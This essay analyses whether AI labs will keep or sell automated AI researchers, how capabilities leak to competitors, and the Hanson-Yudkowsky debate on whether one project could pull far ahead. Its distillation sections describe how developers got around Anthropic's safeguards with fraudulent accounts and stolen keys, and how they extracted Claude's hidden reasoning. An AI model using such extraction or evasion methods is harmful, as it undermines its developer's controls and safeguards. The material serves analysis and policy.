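The instrument maker Applied Biosystems sold its best machine, a fast new DNA sequencer called the Prism 3700, to the main rival of its sister company, Celera. In the late 1990s Applied Biosystems was a division of Perkin-Elmer (later renamed PE Corporation), which created Celera in 1998 to sequence the human genome with these machines by 2001, for about $200 million, and to sell access to the databases. The rival was the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which was already working to sequence the genome and gave its data away.

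Perkin-Elmer, Celera's parent company, supplied DNA analyzers to both Celera and its rival, the public Human Genome Project. *Human Genome Project Labs to Utilize Perkin-Elmer DNA Analyzer* (Drug Discovery Online, May 1999) reported that three of the public project's main laboratories had ordered 162 of the machines in about a month. The public project began using the machine almost as soon as Celera did.

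This made commercial sense for the parent. Its instrument business had revenue of more than $1.2 billion a year, and Celera was a start-up. Citeline's *Big Foot* reports that the creation of Celera immediately increased sales of the sequencer, and that the extra revenue paid for the start-up. Sales probably rose partly because public laboratories needed faster machines to keep up with Celera.

Celera's lead did not last. Celera and the public project jointly announced drafts of the genome in June 2000. Celera had hoped to earn most of its income from subscriptions to its databases, but potential customers could now get a similar sequence for free, and the company soon turned to developing drugs. Its parent company had made money from the race even though Celera gained no lasting advantage.

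### Google's TPU chips

Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are chips for training and running AI models. The project began in 2013, when Jeff Dean, now chief scientist of Google's AI lab, calculated that giving 100 million people speech recognition for a few minutes a day would require twice as many computers as Google had. According to TechSpot's *Google is spending billions*, Google at first kept the chips for its own products, such as search, and later rented them out through its cloud business. Rentals began in 2018.

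Some of the largest TPU customers now compete with Google in AI. In October 2025, Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million TPUs, and the following April it agreed to take another 3.5 gigawatts of capacity from 2027, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. OpenAI has rented TPUs since 2025. It now intends to buy some, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026), though neither company has confirmed this.

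Until late 2025, customers could use Google's TPU chips only through its cloud, as The Decoder's *Google Cloud aims to capture ten percent of Nvidia's annual revenue* noted. Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google first delivered them to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026. By October, Meta was using TPUs to run AI for its products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

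Google had good reason to supply its rivals with chips, since they could buy them elsewhere. TechSpot cites an estimate that Nvidia has more than 90% of the AI chip market. Google also has a stake in Anthropic, one of the competitors it supplies, so it shares in Anthropic's success. Google Cloud's sales more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that TPU systems contributed meaningfully to the growth.

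However, Ghoshal notes that Google keeps most of its TPUs, which it either uses itself or rents out through its cloud. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July that the company's first priority was to keep enough computing power to compete at the frontier of AI.

Google's own researchers have still been short of computing power. "Every TPU has three suitors," the AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher who wanted to improve how AI models understand images, left because he didn't think he could get enough computing power for the project there.

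The effect of selling TPUs on Google's lead in AI is unclear. Anthropic uses them to train models that compete with Google's, but it also uses chips from Nvidia and Amazon and might have bought more of those if Google had not sold it TPUs.

### What led owners to sell or keep their tools

| Tool | First users | How outsiders got access | Delay | What happened to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | IBM and other electronics companies | New vendors sold similar tools | About 20 years | Commercial tools replaced much of the in-house work |
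| Chemical process designs | Large producers | Engineering firms sold designs, and producers followed | Several decades | Newcomers could enter more easily |
| Medallion's trading methods | Renaissance | They could invest until 2005–06 but never use the methods | Never sold | It lasted, but the fund stayed small |
| Prism 3700 sequencer | Applied Biosystems and Celera | They bought the machine | Almost none | Celera and its rival announced drafts together |
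| TPU chips | Google | They rented the chips, then bought them | 5 years to rental and 13 to direct sale, from 2013 | Unclear |

IBM and the chemical producers lost exclusive use of their tools as other firms developed equivalents, without making one clear decision to sell. Once equivalents existed, refusing to sell protected very little. How quickly outsiders can build something similar may therefore matter more than what the first owner wants. Outsiders took about two decades to do so in chip design. Abramovitch estimates that open-source AI models are 6 to 12 months behind the best models.

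Vendors could build these equivalents because many customers with similar needs shared the high development cost. AI agents that write code and run experiments also have many potential customers, including banks and drug companies as well as AI developers. But only a few companies train the very largest models, so a tool that helps only with such training has few possible buyers, nearly all of them competitors of the lab that made it. From Rosenberg's account, we would expect a large market in general research agents and a much smaller one, or none, in the most specialised tools.

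Owners had the strongest reason to keep a tool in-house when its profits would disappear if others used it. Renaissance's trading models are the extreme case. Chip-design software is near the other extreme, since a chip maker's simulator works just as well when a competitor has the same one. An automated AI researcher falls between the two. If it finds a cheaper training method, the lab still saves money when a rival finds the same method, but it loses its cost advantage over that rival.

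Secrecy also works better for some tools than for others. Medallion's investors received money, which revealed little about the fund's methods. Chemical processes were harder to keep secret because others could learn about them from the people who built and ran the plants, so producers relied heavily on patents. A patent requires the owner to publish the method but lets the owner charge others for using it. A lab that rents out an automated researcher has less protection than Renaissance had with Medallion, because customers see the researcher's work and the lab often can't rely on patents as the chemical companies did.

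### How automated researchers differ from these tools

None of the five tools could do much to improve itself, though some helped a little. IBM's computers helped engineers design chips for better computers, and Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve its next TPUs. But people did most of the work in each round and had to manufacture the new chips before they could benefit. Celera's sequencers produced DNA data, which didn't help anyone build a faster sequencer.

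Keeping one of these tools in-house could therefore give its owner a lasting advantage, as it did for Renaissance, but the tool did little to widen that advantage. If leads in AI research do compound, a lab with a large lead may want to keep its best system more than the owners of these earlier tools wanted to keep theirs.

Most of the earlier owners also had a limited need for their own tools, so selling them to others did not reduce internal use. IBM needed only enough design software for the chips it was designing, and a chemical producer needed designs only for the plants it could afford to build. An AI lab can always use another copy of an automated researcher to run another experiment, as long as it has the chips. The closest precedent is the TPU, which Google supplies to competitors even though its own researchers are short of chips.

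Higher costs give AI labs more reason to sell than these earlier companies had. Chip makers could get good design tools for a small part of their revenue, and, according to Bloomberg's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box*, Renaissance needed only about 300 employees. A lab with computing bills like Anthropic's can't turn customers away as Renaissance did unless its research soon earns money in some other way.

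These five cases show how tools can spread or stay private, but not how often each happens. Outsiders eventually got four of the five tools. That doesn't mean automated researchers have an 80% chance of becoming widely available, because historians are more likely to write about a tool that became an industry than one that a company quietly used for 30 years and then abandoned. Medallion is a rare exception, a secret method that became famous because its results were spectacular.

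## How methods and capabilities leak to competitors

Renaissance kept the Medallion fund's methods secret with a small staff and no product that revealed how the methods worked. The leading AI labs employ thousands of people and sell their models to the public, so they have more trouble keeping secrets. A competitor can learn from a lab's papers, its former staff or its models' answers. It can also download an open-weight model, steal what the lab won't sell, or learn from the news that something works.

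### Papers and departing staff

A paper can give competitors a complete method on the day it appears. One example is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cites a 2015 paper on the technique by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, all then at Google. US security agencies now accuse Chinese companies of using distillation to copy Google's models, among others.

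A lab can slow this kind of leak by publishing less. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld both, along with the training method, and cited competition and safety as reasons. Epoch AI's table of models includes estimates of the computing power used to train nearly all the leading open-weight models of 2025, but only a few of the closed ones. This difference is weaker evidence, because anyone can work out an open model's size from its weights.

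Labs still publish some research in detail. Anthropic, for example, described its safety experiment with nine copies of Claude. But it redacted METR's account of what was speeding up Anthropic's research, to avoid helping other developers. These examples suggest that labs have become more selective about which methods they publish, though they don't show how much publication has fallen overall.

Researchers who change employers take knowledge that papers often leave out, such as which ideas failed and which small experiments gave misleading results, and the new employer can benefit from it immediately. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can stop people from taking documents, but it is hard to stop them from avoiding an approach they remember failing. A lab can limit the damage by telling fewer people about each project, but its own researchers then learn less from one another.

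### Distillation from a model on sale

To distil a model, a competitor sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The most useful answers include the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A competitor can also have the model grade answers, then use the grades to train its own model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

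Distillation can begin soon after a model goes on sale. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, was already distilling Anthropic's models when Anthropic released a new one, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Collecting enough answers to train on takes longer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Even at that peak rate, collecting them all would have taken about 50 days.

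Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers get around this with false identities and stolen payment details. When Anthropic bans one group of accounts, the resellers switch to another. Anthropic also hides Claude's full reasoning, but one developer tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick to extract it. Most failed, and the developer used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Stricter checks would catch more of this activity, but Toner points out that labs also want their products to be easy to use.

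### Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

The dispute grew after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and US officials claimed it was built on stolen American technology. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence of distillation and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

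Anthropic added in September that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, which would look much like ordinary use.

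Anthropic also described how Moonshot obtained Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude sends customers a coded reference to its reasoning so it can resume from there later. Moonshot saved these references, started new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. In total, Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot.

Moonshot declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Three US security agencies had made similar accusations on 8 September, saying that six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. China's Commerce Ministry had already replied that the agencies' claims had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a normal technical and commercial matter, according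 to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*.

China's Ministry of Commerce has argued that Chinese companies release their models very soon after comparable American ones, and that some are ahead in certain abilities. The close release dates suggest that Chinese developers can do much of the work themselves, but they don't rule out distillation, since Anthropic says it caught MiniMax collecting answers for a model that was still in training.

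Anthropic can see which accounts used Claude, but it can't see Moonshot's training runs, so it has to infer how much Kimi learned from Claude. Outsiders can't check most of its evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in the dispute, because Moonshot competes with it and Anthropic uses distillation as an argument for export controls on chips. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that at the end of September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, but OpenAI competes with Moonshot too.

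### How far open-weight models are behind

An open-weight release gives competitors a whole working model at once, and nobody can cut off their access by banning an account. But competitors first have to wait for open-weight developers to catch up with the best closed models. The length of that wait depends on the developers' own research as well as what they learn from others, so it isn't a direct measure of leakage.

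For Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) calculated the lag using Epoch's capabilities index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time from that date to the day in question, averaged over all the days.

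Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Judged only by these scores, K2.6 was five months behind on its first day, and the gap grew by a day each day until a better open-weight model appeared.

Because the scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times with random samples of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples, they counted it as having plausibly caught up. This generous test gave an average lag of four months, which rose to six when they required the open-weight model to have the higher score. The average gap of 8 points also implies a longer lag, about seven months at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year.

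Epoch AI earlier found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The newer estimate of 8 points has a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, so the gap may hardly have changed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far an open-weight model lagged behind closed models in cybersecurity by finding an older closed model that performed about as well, then counting the months between their releases. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with earlier Claude models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it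 ran fewer of these tests.

Other estimates use similar comparisons. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a general index of model ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer result for cybersecurity:

| Estimate | Abilities measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
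| Edwards and Emberson | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

A competitor that is only a short time behind can still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models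 by a wide margin*.

The general estimates may also be too low because they rely on public benchmarks, which developers can train for. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Some of that difference may instead come from hosting, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, which may not run the open-weight models as well as their developers would.

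All these estimates compare released models. Suppose a lab uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and an equally good open-weight model appears four months after that. The published lag is four months, but the lab had the ability seven months before the open-weight release. If the open-weight developer also held its model back, the gap between the two companies' internal models is less than seven months.

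### Stolen code and stolen access

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished model, while stolen code and documents can reveal how the lab built it. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Labs can make theft harder by restricting who can open the files and how much data can leave their computers.

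A thief can also steal access to a model without stealing its weights. In its September report, Anthropic says that resellers often give Chinese developers access to Claude with API keys (codes that let a program use a model) stolen from legitimate customers. A criminal group used another stolen key for about three weeks while attacking other organisations. Unlike a stolen copy of the weights, stolen access can be cut off, because the owner can cancel the key after noticing the theft.

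### Learning that something works

Even if a lab reveals nothing about its methods, competitors learn immediately from a successful model that a goal is achievable. This can save them years of pursuing alternatives, but they still have to work out the method and get enough chips to use it.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* gives two examples of how long open-weight models have taken to follow OpenAI's. It took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering. DeepSeek released the first really capable open-weight reasoning model four months later, though it hadn't fully caught up with OpenAI. DeepSeek knew that OpenAI's approach worked, but that may not be the only reason it was so quick. It could also build on published research, and OpenAI has complained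 of distillation since early 2025.

### What changes when a lab keeps a model in-house

Competitors need access to a model to distil it. All the distillation Anthropic had detected since February targeted models on general sale. It saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only vetted customers could use, although it may have missed some. Fewer people need to know about a purely internal model, and competitors may not know it exists.

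This protection weakens when the lab sells a product that the internal model helped to build, because competitors can distil it. Announcing results also gives away information. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, competitors learned that about 10,000 coordinated agents could solve a problem of that difficulty.

An internal automated researcher is also more valuable to a thief. A stolen chatbot would help a competitor sell a cheaper chatbot, but a stolen automated researcher could work on the competitor's next model. If the lab had trained it further on private code and past experiments, the weights might also contain some of the lab's methods. Keeping automated researchers in-house therefore prevents gradual leaks through sales, but makes a single successful theft more damaging.

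### Copying a model and reproducing the research behind it

A competitor that copies a finished model gets the abilities that model had when it was copied. To build the next model, the competitor also needs data, training software, chips, and people or agents who can decide what to try next. Without these, it has to copy again whenever the leader improves. According to Axios, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as labs get better at blocking distillation.

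Some competitors have also tried to reproduce the research process. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* says OpenAI reported that Chinese groups had designed distillation campaigns to recreate its whole training pipeline. Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude and also used it to help develop training tasks, research new model designs and build internal software for developing models. Banning Alibaba's accounts would stop further help, but Alibaba would keep what it had already built.

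Automated researchers blur the distinction between leaking methods and leaking capabilities, because a copy of the model could do part of the research needed to build its successor. A competitor with a copy would still need the chips to run its experiments, and might have to repeat many the original lab had already tried.

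## Can one lab out-innovate the rest of the world?

A lab can try to keep its discoveries from competitors, but it also depends on discoveries made elsewhere. OpenAI built on Google's transformer design, for example, and every lab reads other people's papers. To pull far ahead of everyone else, a lab would need to learn more from its own research than from outsiders. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of their 2008 blog posts, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether this could happen. "Foom" is their word for AI rapidly improving itself. Both thought AI could speed up progress enormously, but Hanson expected the gains to spread through the economy, while Yudkowsky thought a single project could keep most of them.

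### Hanson's argument from many small advances

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. UberTool might sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It does this until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

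The closest real example Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that a useful tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few important ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

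Hanson thought the same was true of AI. He distinguished a system's architecture, its few most important design choices, from its content, the many smaller parts that developers can improve separately. If AI improves mainly through content, and developers share common standards, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a single project would need a rapid series of architectural breakthroughs. Even twenty of them, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would multiply it by only about a million (2²⁰), which Hanson considered nowhere near enough to turn an unnoticed AI into one that could take over the world.

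Hanson made the case again in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He asked how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could improve software faster than everyone else combined. Teams that make better software usually sell access to it, which pays for their next project and lets others build on their work. A secretive project gives up this income. If better software makes it easier to write more software, the rest of the world benefits too. Hanson compared Bostrom's scenario to imagining, in the year 1000, that a blacksmith could forge "industry" and use it as a weapon, when industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

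He made one exception, for computer emulations of human brains. An emulation that almost works has little use, so the group that made the final breakthrough could gain a great deal at once. Automated AI research has not developed this way so far. OpenAI's agents, for example, were already useful before they doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours, which took about seven months.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson put the chance that one AI grows explosively and radically changes its goals at much less than one percent. He argued that very sudden advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time are each rare, so all three together must be rarer still. The argument is less persuasive if the three tend to occur together. The leading labs' models are broadly useful by design, and the labs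 already keep some of them private, though for months rather than decades.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson listed factors that affect how far the winner of a technology race gets ahead. The gap grows if early success makes later success easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if competitors copy one another, need one another's products or own shares in one another (Google owns shares in Anthropic, for example). Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. An AI that gets better at AI research is a better researcher in the next round, whereas Engelbart's mouse made computers easier to use but didn't improve the brains of the people designing the next tool.

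Yudkowsky accepted that a 50% local advantage doesn't grow into much if most of the research a group benefits from comes from elsewhere. But he expected AI projects to have trouble using one another's work. Two AIs with different designs would store what they learned in incompatible forms, and in 2008 developers couldn't buy learned knowledge ready-made and add it to a new system. An AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code, so improvements would stay within the project that made them.

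Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many designs and then converge on a few standards, which makes sharing easier. His account is closer to what happened. The transformer became the common design, and distillation works even between models that differ internally. Open-weight models are the off-the-shelf knowledge that Yudkowsky said didn't exist. Improvements stay inside a lab today mostly because the lab chooses to keep them secret, rather than because they are incompatible with other systems.

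Hanson did worse on how developers would build capable AI. He dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right design, and he admired Cyc, a project to build a vast database of logically connected facts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, treats Yudkowsky's doubts about Cyc as one of the easier predictions to judge. Today's leading models learn from huge quantities of text, not from a database like Cyc's. But Hanson also said an AI would have to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated knowledge, and training on text gives models roughly that.

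Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, identified the key issue as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", which is how much more mental ability a project gains by using its computing power and algorithms to produce better ones. High returns would let a project's own research grow quickly, but they wouldn't ensure a single winner, because several projects could have them at once. A separate section of the paper covers whether an intelligence explosion would be local or distributed.

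He also warned against measuring research by counting researchers. In the 2008 debate he argued that ten thousand people working for one year can't do what a hundred people could do in a hundred years, although both add up to 10,000 years of work. A lab whose AI researchers are faster or better than those elsewhere may therefore have a larger advantage than its size suggests.

### A formula for shares and spillovers

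One formula can express both arguments. Let *r* be a developer's own research, *R* the whole world's research, and *s* the fraction of other developers' research that it can use:

progress = *r* + *s*(*R* − *r*)

Suppose the world's research adds up to 1 and *s* is 0.5, so that half of each developer's research reaches the others. A leader does 25% of the research and a rival does 5%:

- The leader's progress is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625.
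- The rival's progress is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525.

In this numerical example of Hanson's argument, the leader does five times as much research as its rival but progresses only 1.19 times as fast, because both get most of their progress from other people's work.

Suppose nothing leaks from the leader, though it still learns from everyone else. The rival's progress falls to 0.40, and the ratio rises to 1.56. If the leader also builds a tool that multiplies its own research by five, and keeps it to itself, its progress rises to 1.25 + 0.375 = 1.625, about 4.1 times the rival's.

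If the leader instead sells the tool to everyone and its research leaks as before, all research is five times as productive. The leader's progress is 3.125 and the rival's is 2.625, so the leader's relative advantage returns to 1.19, the same as before the tool existed.

The table gives the leader's progress divided by the rival's for each combination:

| Who has the tool | Half of the leader's research leaks | None of it leaks |
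|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 1.19 | 1.56 |
| Only the leader | 1.59 | 4.06 |
| Everyone | 1.19 | 1.56 |

In this example, the leader needs both an exclusive tool and secret results to get far ahead. If half of its results leak to the rival, even an unlimited tool can't raise the ratio above 2. In general the limit is 1/*s*, where *s* is the share that leaks, so it would be 10 if only a tenth leaked.

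Selling the tool also removes most of the gap, even if the leader keeps its methods secret, provided the rival can use the tool for its own AI research. A lab that sells to banks and drug companies but blocks competitors, as Anthropic partly does with Fable's filter, is closer to the case where only the leader has the tool.

Secrecy could also make the leader lose what it learns from others. In a 1999 essay that he reused in the debate, Hanson criticised "dreams of autarky", meaning futures in which small groups need little from the rest of the world. Suppose other developers responded to the leader's secrecy by sharing nothing with it. Without the tool, the leader would progress at a rate of only 0.25, compared with the rival's 0.40, even though it does five times as much research. With the tool, it would progress at 1.25, about three times the rival's rate. The isolated leader progresses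 faster than the rival if the tool multiplies its research by more than 1.6.

The formula is only a rough guide. It counts a discovery twice if two labs make it separately, and it assumes that leaks are immediate. A rival that receives half of the leader's research a year late may progress at the predicted rate but still be a year behind.

### What each side has to assume

Hanson's case is strongest against a small project. If a project does a share *a* of the world's research, it must multiply its own output by more than (1 − *a*)/*a* to do more than everyone else combined, assuming that the others don't speed up:

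| Share of world research | Multiplier needed to exceed everyone else |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 3 |

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the usual intelligence explosion scenario as one AI system and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale. The leading labs no longer fit that description. A threefold improvement is large, but much easier to imagine than a thousandfold one.

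Both arguments depend on who has access to research and tools, as well as on whether progress comes from a few great insights or many small ones. Hanson's requires that useful research keep spreading between developers, or that most of them have the tools that speed up research. Yudkowsky's requires that one project have a much better tool than anyone else and keep both the tool and its discoveries to itself.

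Recent progress gives some support to Hanson's view that progress comes from many small advances. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) cites two analysts who attribute most improvements in AI's intelligence per unit of computation to better data rather than better algorithms. He also describes how an engineer at the company Mechanize spends about a week building each practice task, which is meant to fix a single fault in a leading AI model.

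But many small advances could all come from one company. A lab with 30,000 automated researchers could have thousands of them fixing small faults at once, and would own all the results. Hanson's large community of toolmakers could then exist inside one data centre. That community would be less varied, so the lab would still gain from the ideas of people and AI systems elsewhere.

Yudkowsky described three ways a technology could develop. Progress might be smooth enough that nobody dominates even if developers share nothing. It might compound, so that one developer gets far ahead unless they all share. Or sharing might not help, because one discovery gives its owner an overwhelming advantage or because progress is naturally hard to share. He thought nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, was probably the second kind, but that sharing wouldn't be enough for AI.

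Hanson asked for better evidence that AI was so different from earlier technologies. He also warned that developers could create a winner-take-all contest just by expecting one, because each would stop sharing with the others. In the example, if only the leader keeps its work secret, the ratio rises from 1.19 to 1.56 before anyone has built the tool.

The record of released models looks more like the cases with a small ratio. Epoch AI estimated the average gap between open-weight and closed models at 7 points and later at 8, for periods centered about 21 months apart. If closed models gained 14 points a year, they would have gained about 25 points in that time and open-weight models about 24, a ratio of 1.04. If the later gap was 11 points, the top of Epoch AI's range, the ratio would be about 1.2. But unreleased models could have pulled further ahead without affecting these figures.

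METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled doesn't show that the company is widening its lead either. If everyone else's research stayed the same, the hypothetical leader's research would have to become 3.5 times as productive for its progress to double. If every developer doubled its research, the leader's progress would also double, but the ratio would stay at 1.19. To tell these cases apart, METR would need similar access to Anthropic's competitors.

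### How much of the world's research one lab does

The example's 25% share is invented, and the leading labs' published figures allow only a rough check. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That would be a quarter of the world's spending on such computing if the total were about $24 billion. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies also train large models, so Anthropic's share may be well below a quarter. The same calculation isn't possible for OpenAI because its listing papers are confidential.

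A lab's share of spending only roughly measures its share of research, because two labs can learn different amounts from the same number of chips. Counting researchers would give a different estimate, since universities and small companies employ many of them. Most can't afford experiments on the largest models, but their discoveries may still be valuable to a lab that can.

Automation is likely to make computing power a better measure of a lab's share of the world's research than headcount. If agents do most of the research, that share will depend on how many chips the lab has and how well its agents use them. A lab with 10% of the chips would need agents nine times as productive per chip as everyone else's to match the rest of the world. If its rivals build or buy agents of similar quality, its share of research will stay close to its share of chips.

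### Knowledge from customers, factories and laboratories

Even a lab that did most of the world's AI research might need knowledge that AI research can't produce. Reed argues that a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers would not quickly learn to cure Alzheimer's disease, design better military drones or run a large company. He says models get good at what they can practise, and a lab lacks the records they would need to practise most jobs.

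The internet contains plenty of writing about most jobs, but rarely a step-by-step record of someone doing them. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. His main exception is coding, because programmers leave behind the code itself. He says AI would be much worse at programming if the internet had never existed, and that most other jobs are in that position today.

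A more efficient learning method would need fewer examples, but Reed replies that it can't help if there are none. Simulation is also limited, because the AI needs a way to check that success in the simulation means success in the real world. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. According to Reed, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the programming benchmark SWE-bench. An isolated lab could keep improving its scores without noticing that its models weren't getting better at the real task.

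Some information doesn't exist until people act. Customers may not know what they think of a new product until they can buy it, so no amount of computing could extract their opinion from existing data. Reed extends this argument to AI that learns continuously on the job. A lab could try to invent such a system in its data centre, but it would need to test versions on a wide range of real problems to find out which learns best.

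Reed admits that his claim about the labs' data is partly a guess, but it fits how agents have performed. They have repaired faults that benchmarks can score, but they failed in the open-ended tests by Kirgis and colleagues. Published papers mostly record what worked, so a model learns little from them about when to abandon an idea.

Reed's argument is weaker if skills transfer between tasks. If Barnett is right about foundation models, a lab might need only a little outside data for each job. It could also buy that data or hire experts to produce it. Reed accepts that a lab could build its own factories and record its workers, but expects this to be slow and expensive.

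Selling a model doesn't automatically give the lab this knowledge either. AlphaEvolve's customers can keep their test data private, and a drug company has good reason not to share its failed experiments with a supplier. Reed concludes that companies with valuable data have more bargaining power than they realise.

His argument favours selling some products more than others. A lab can gain knowledge it lacks by selling a model that handles insurance claims or plans laboratory experiments. It would learn much less from selling an automated AI researcher, because it already does AI research itself. The lab could therefore sell models for other industries, learn from their use and still keep its automated researchers in-house.

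### From AI research to other technologies

Hanson's essay on autarky identified two conditions for one group to take over the world through a technology. The group must be able to keep making progress without much outside help, and progress in that one field must be enough to give it power over all the others. Reed's argument is mainly a reason to doubt the second condition. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments on computers, so a lab can do much of it inside a data centre.

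A leader's advantage can differ greatly between fields. Suppose it does 25% of the world's AI research but only 1% of its drug research, and builds a tool that multiplies its own work in both fields by five. With *s* at 0.5, its rate of progress in AI rises from 0.625 to 1.625, a factor of 2.6. Its rate of progress in drug research rises from 0.505 to 0.545, or 8%. Even 8% may be too optimistic, because an AI can't make patients in a clinical trial respond five times as quickly.

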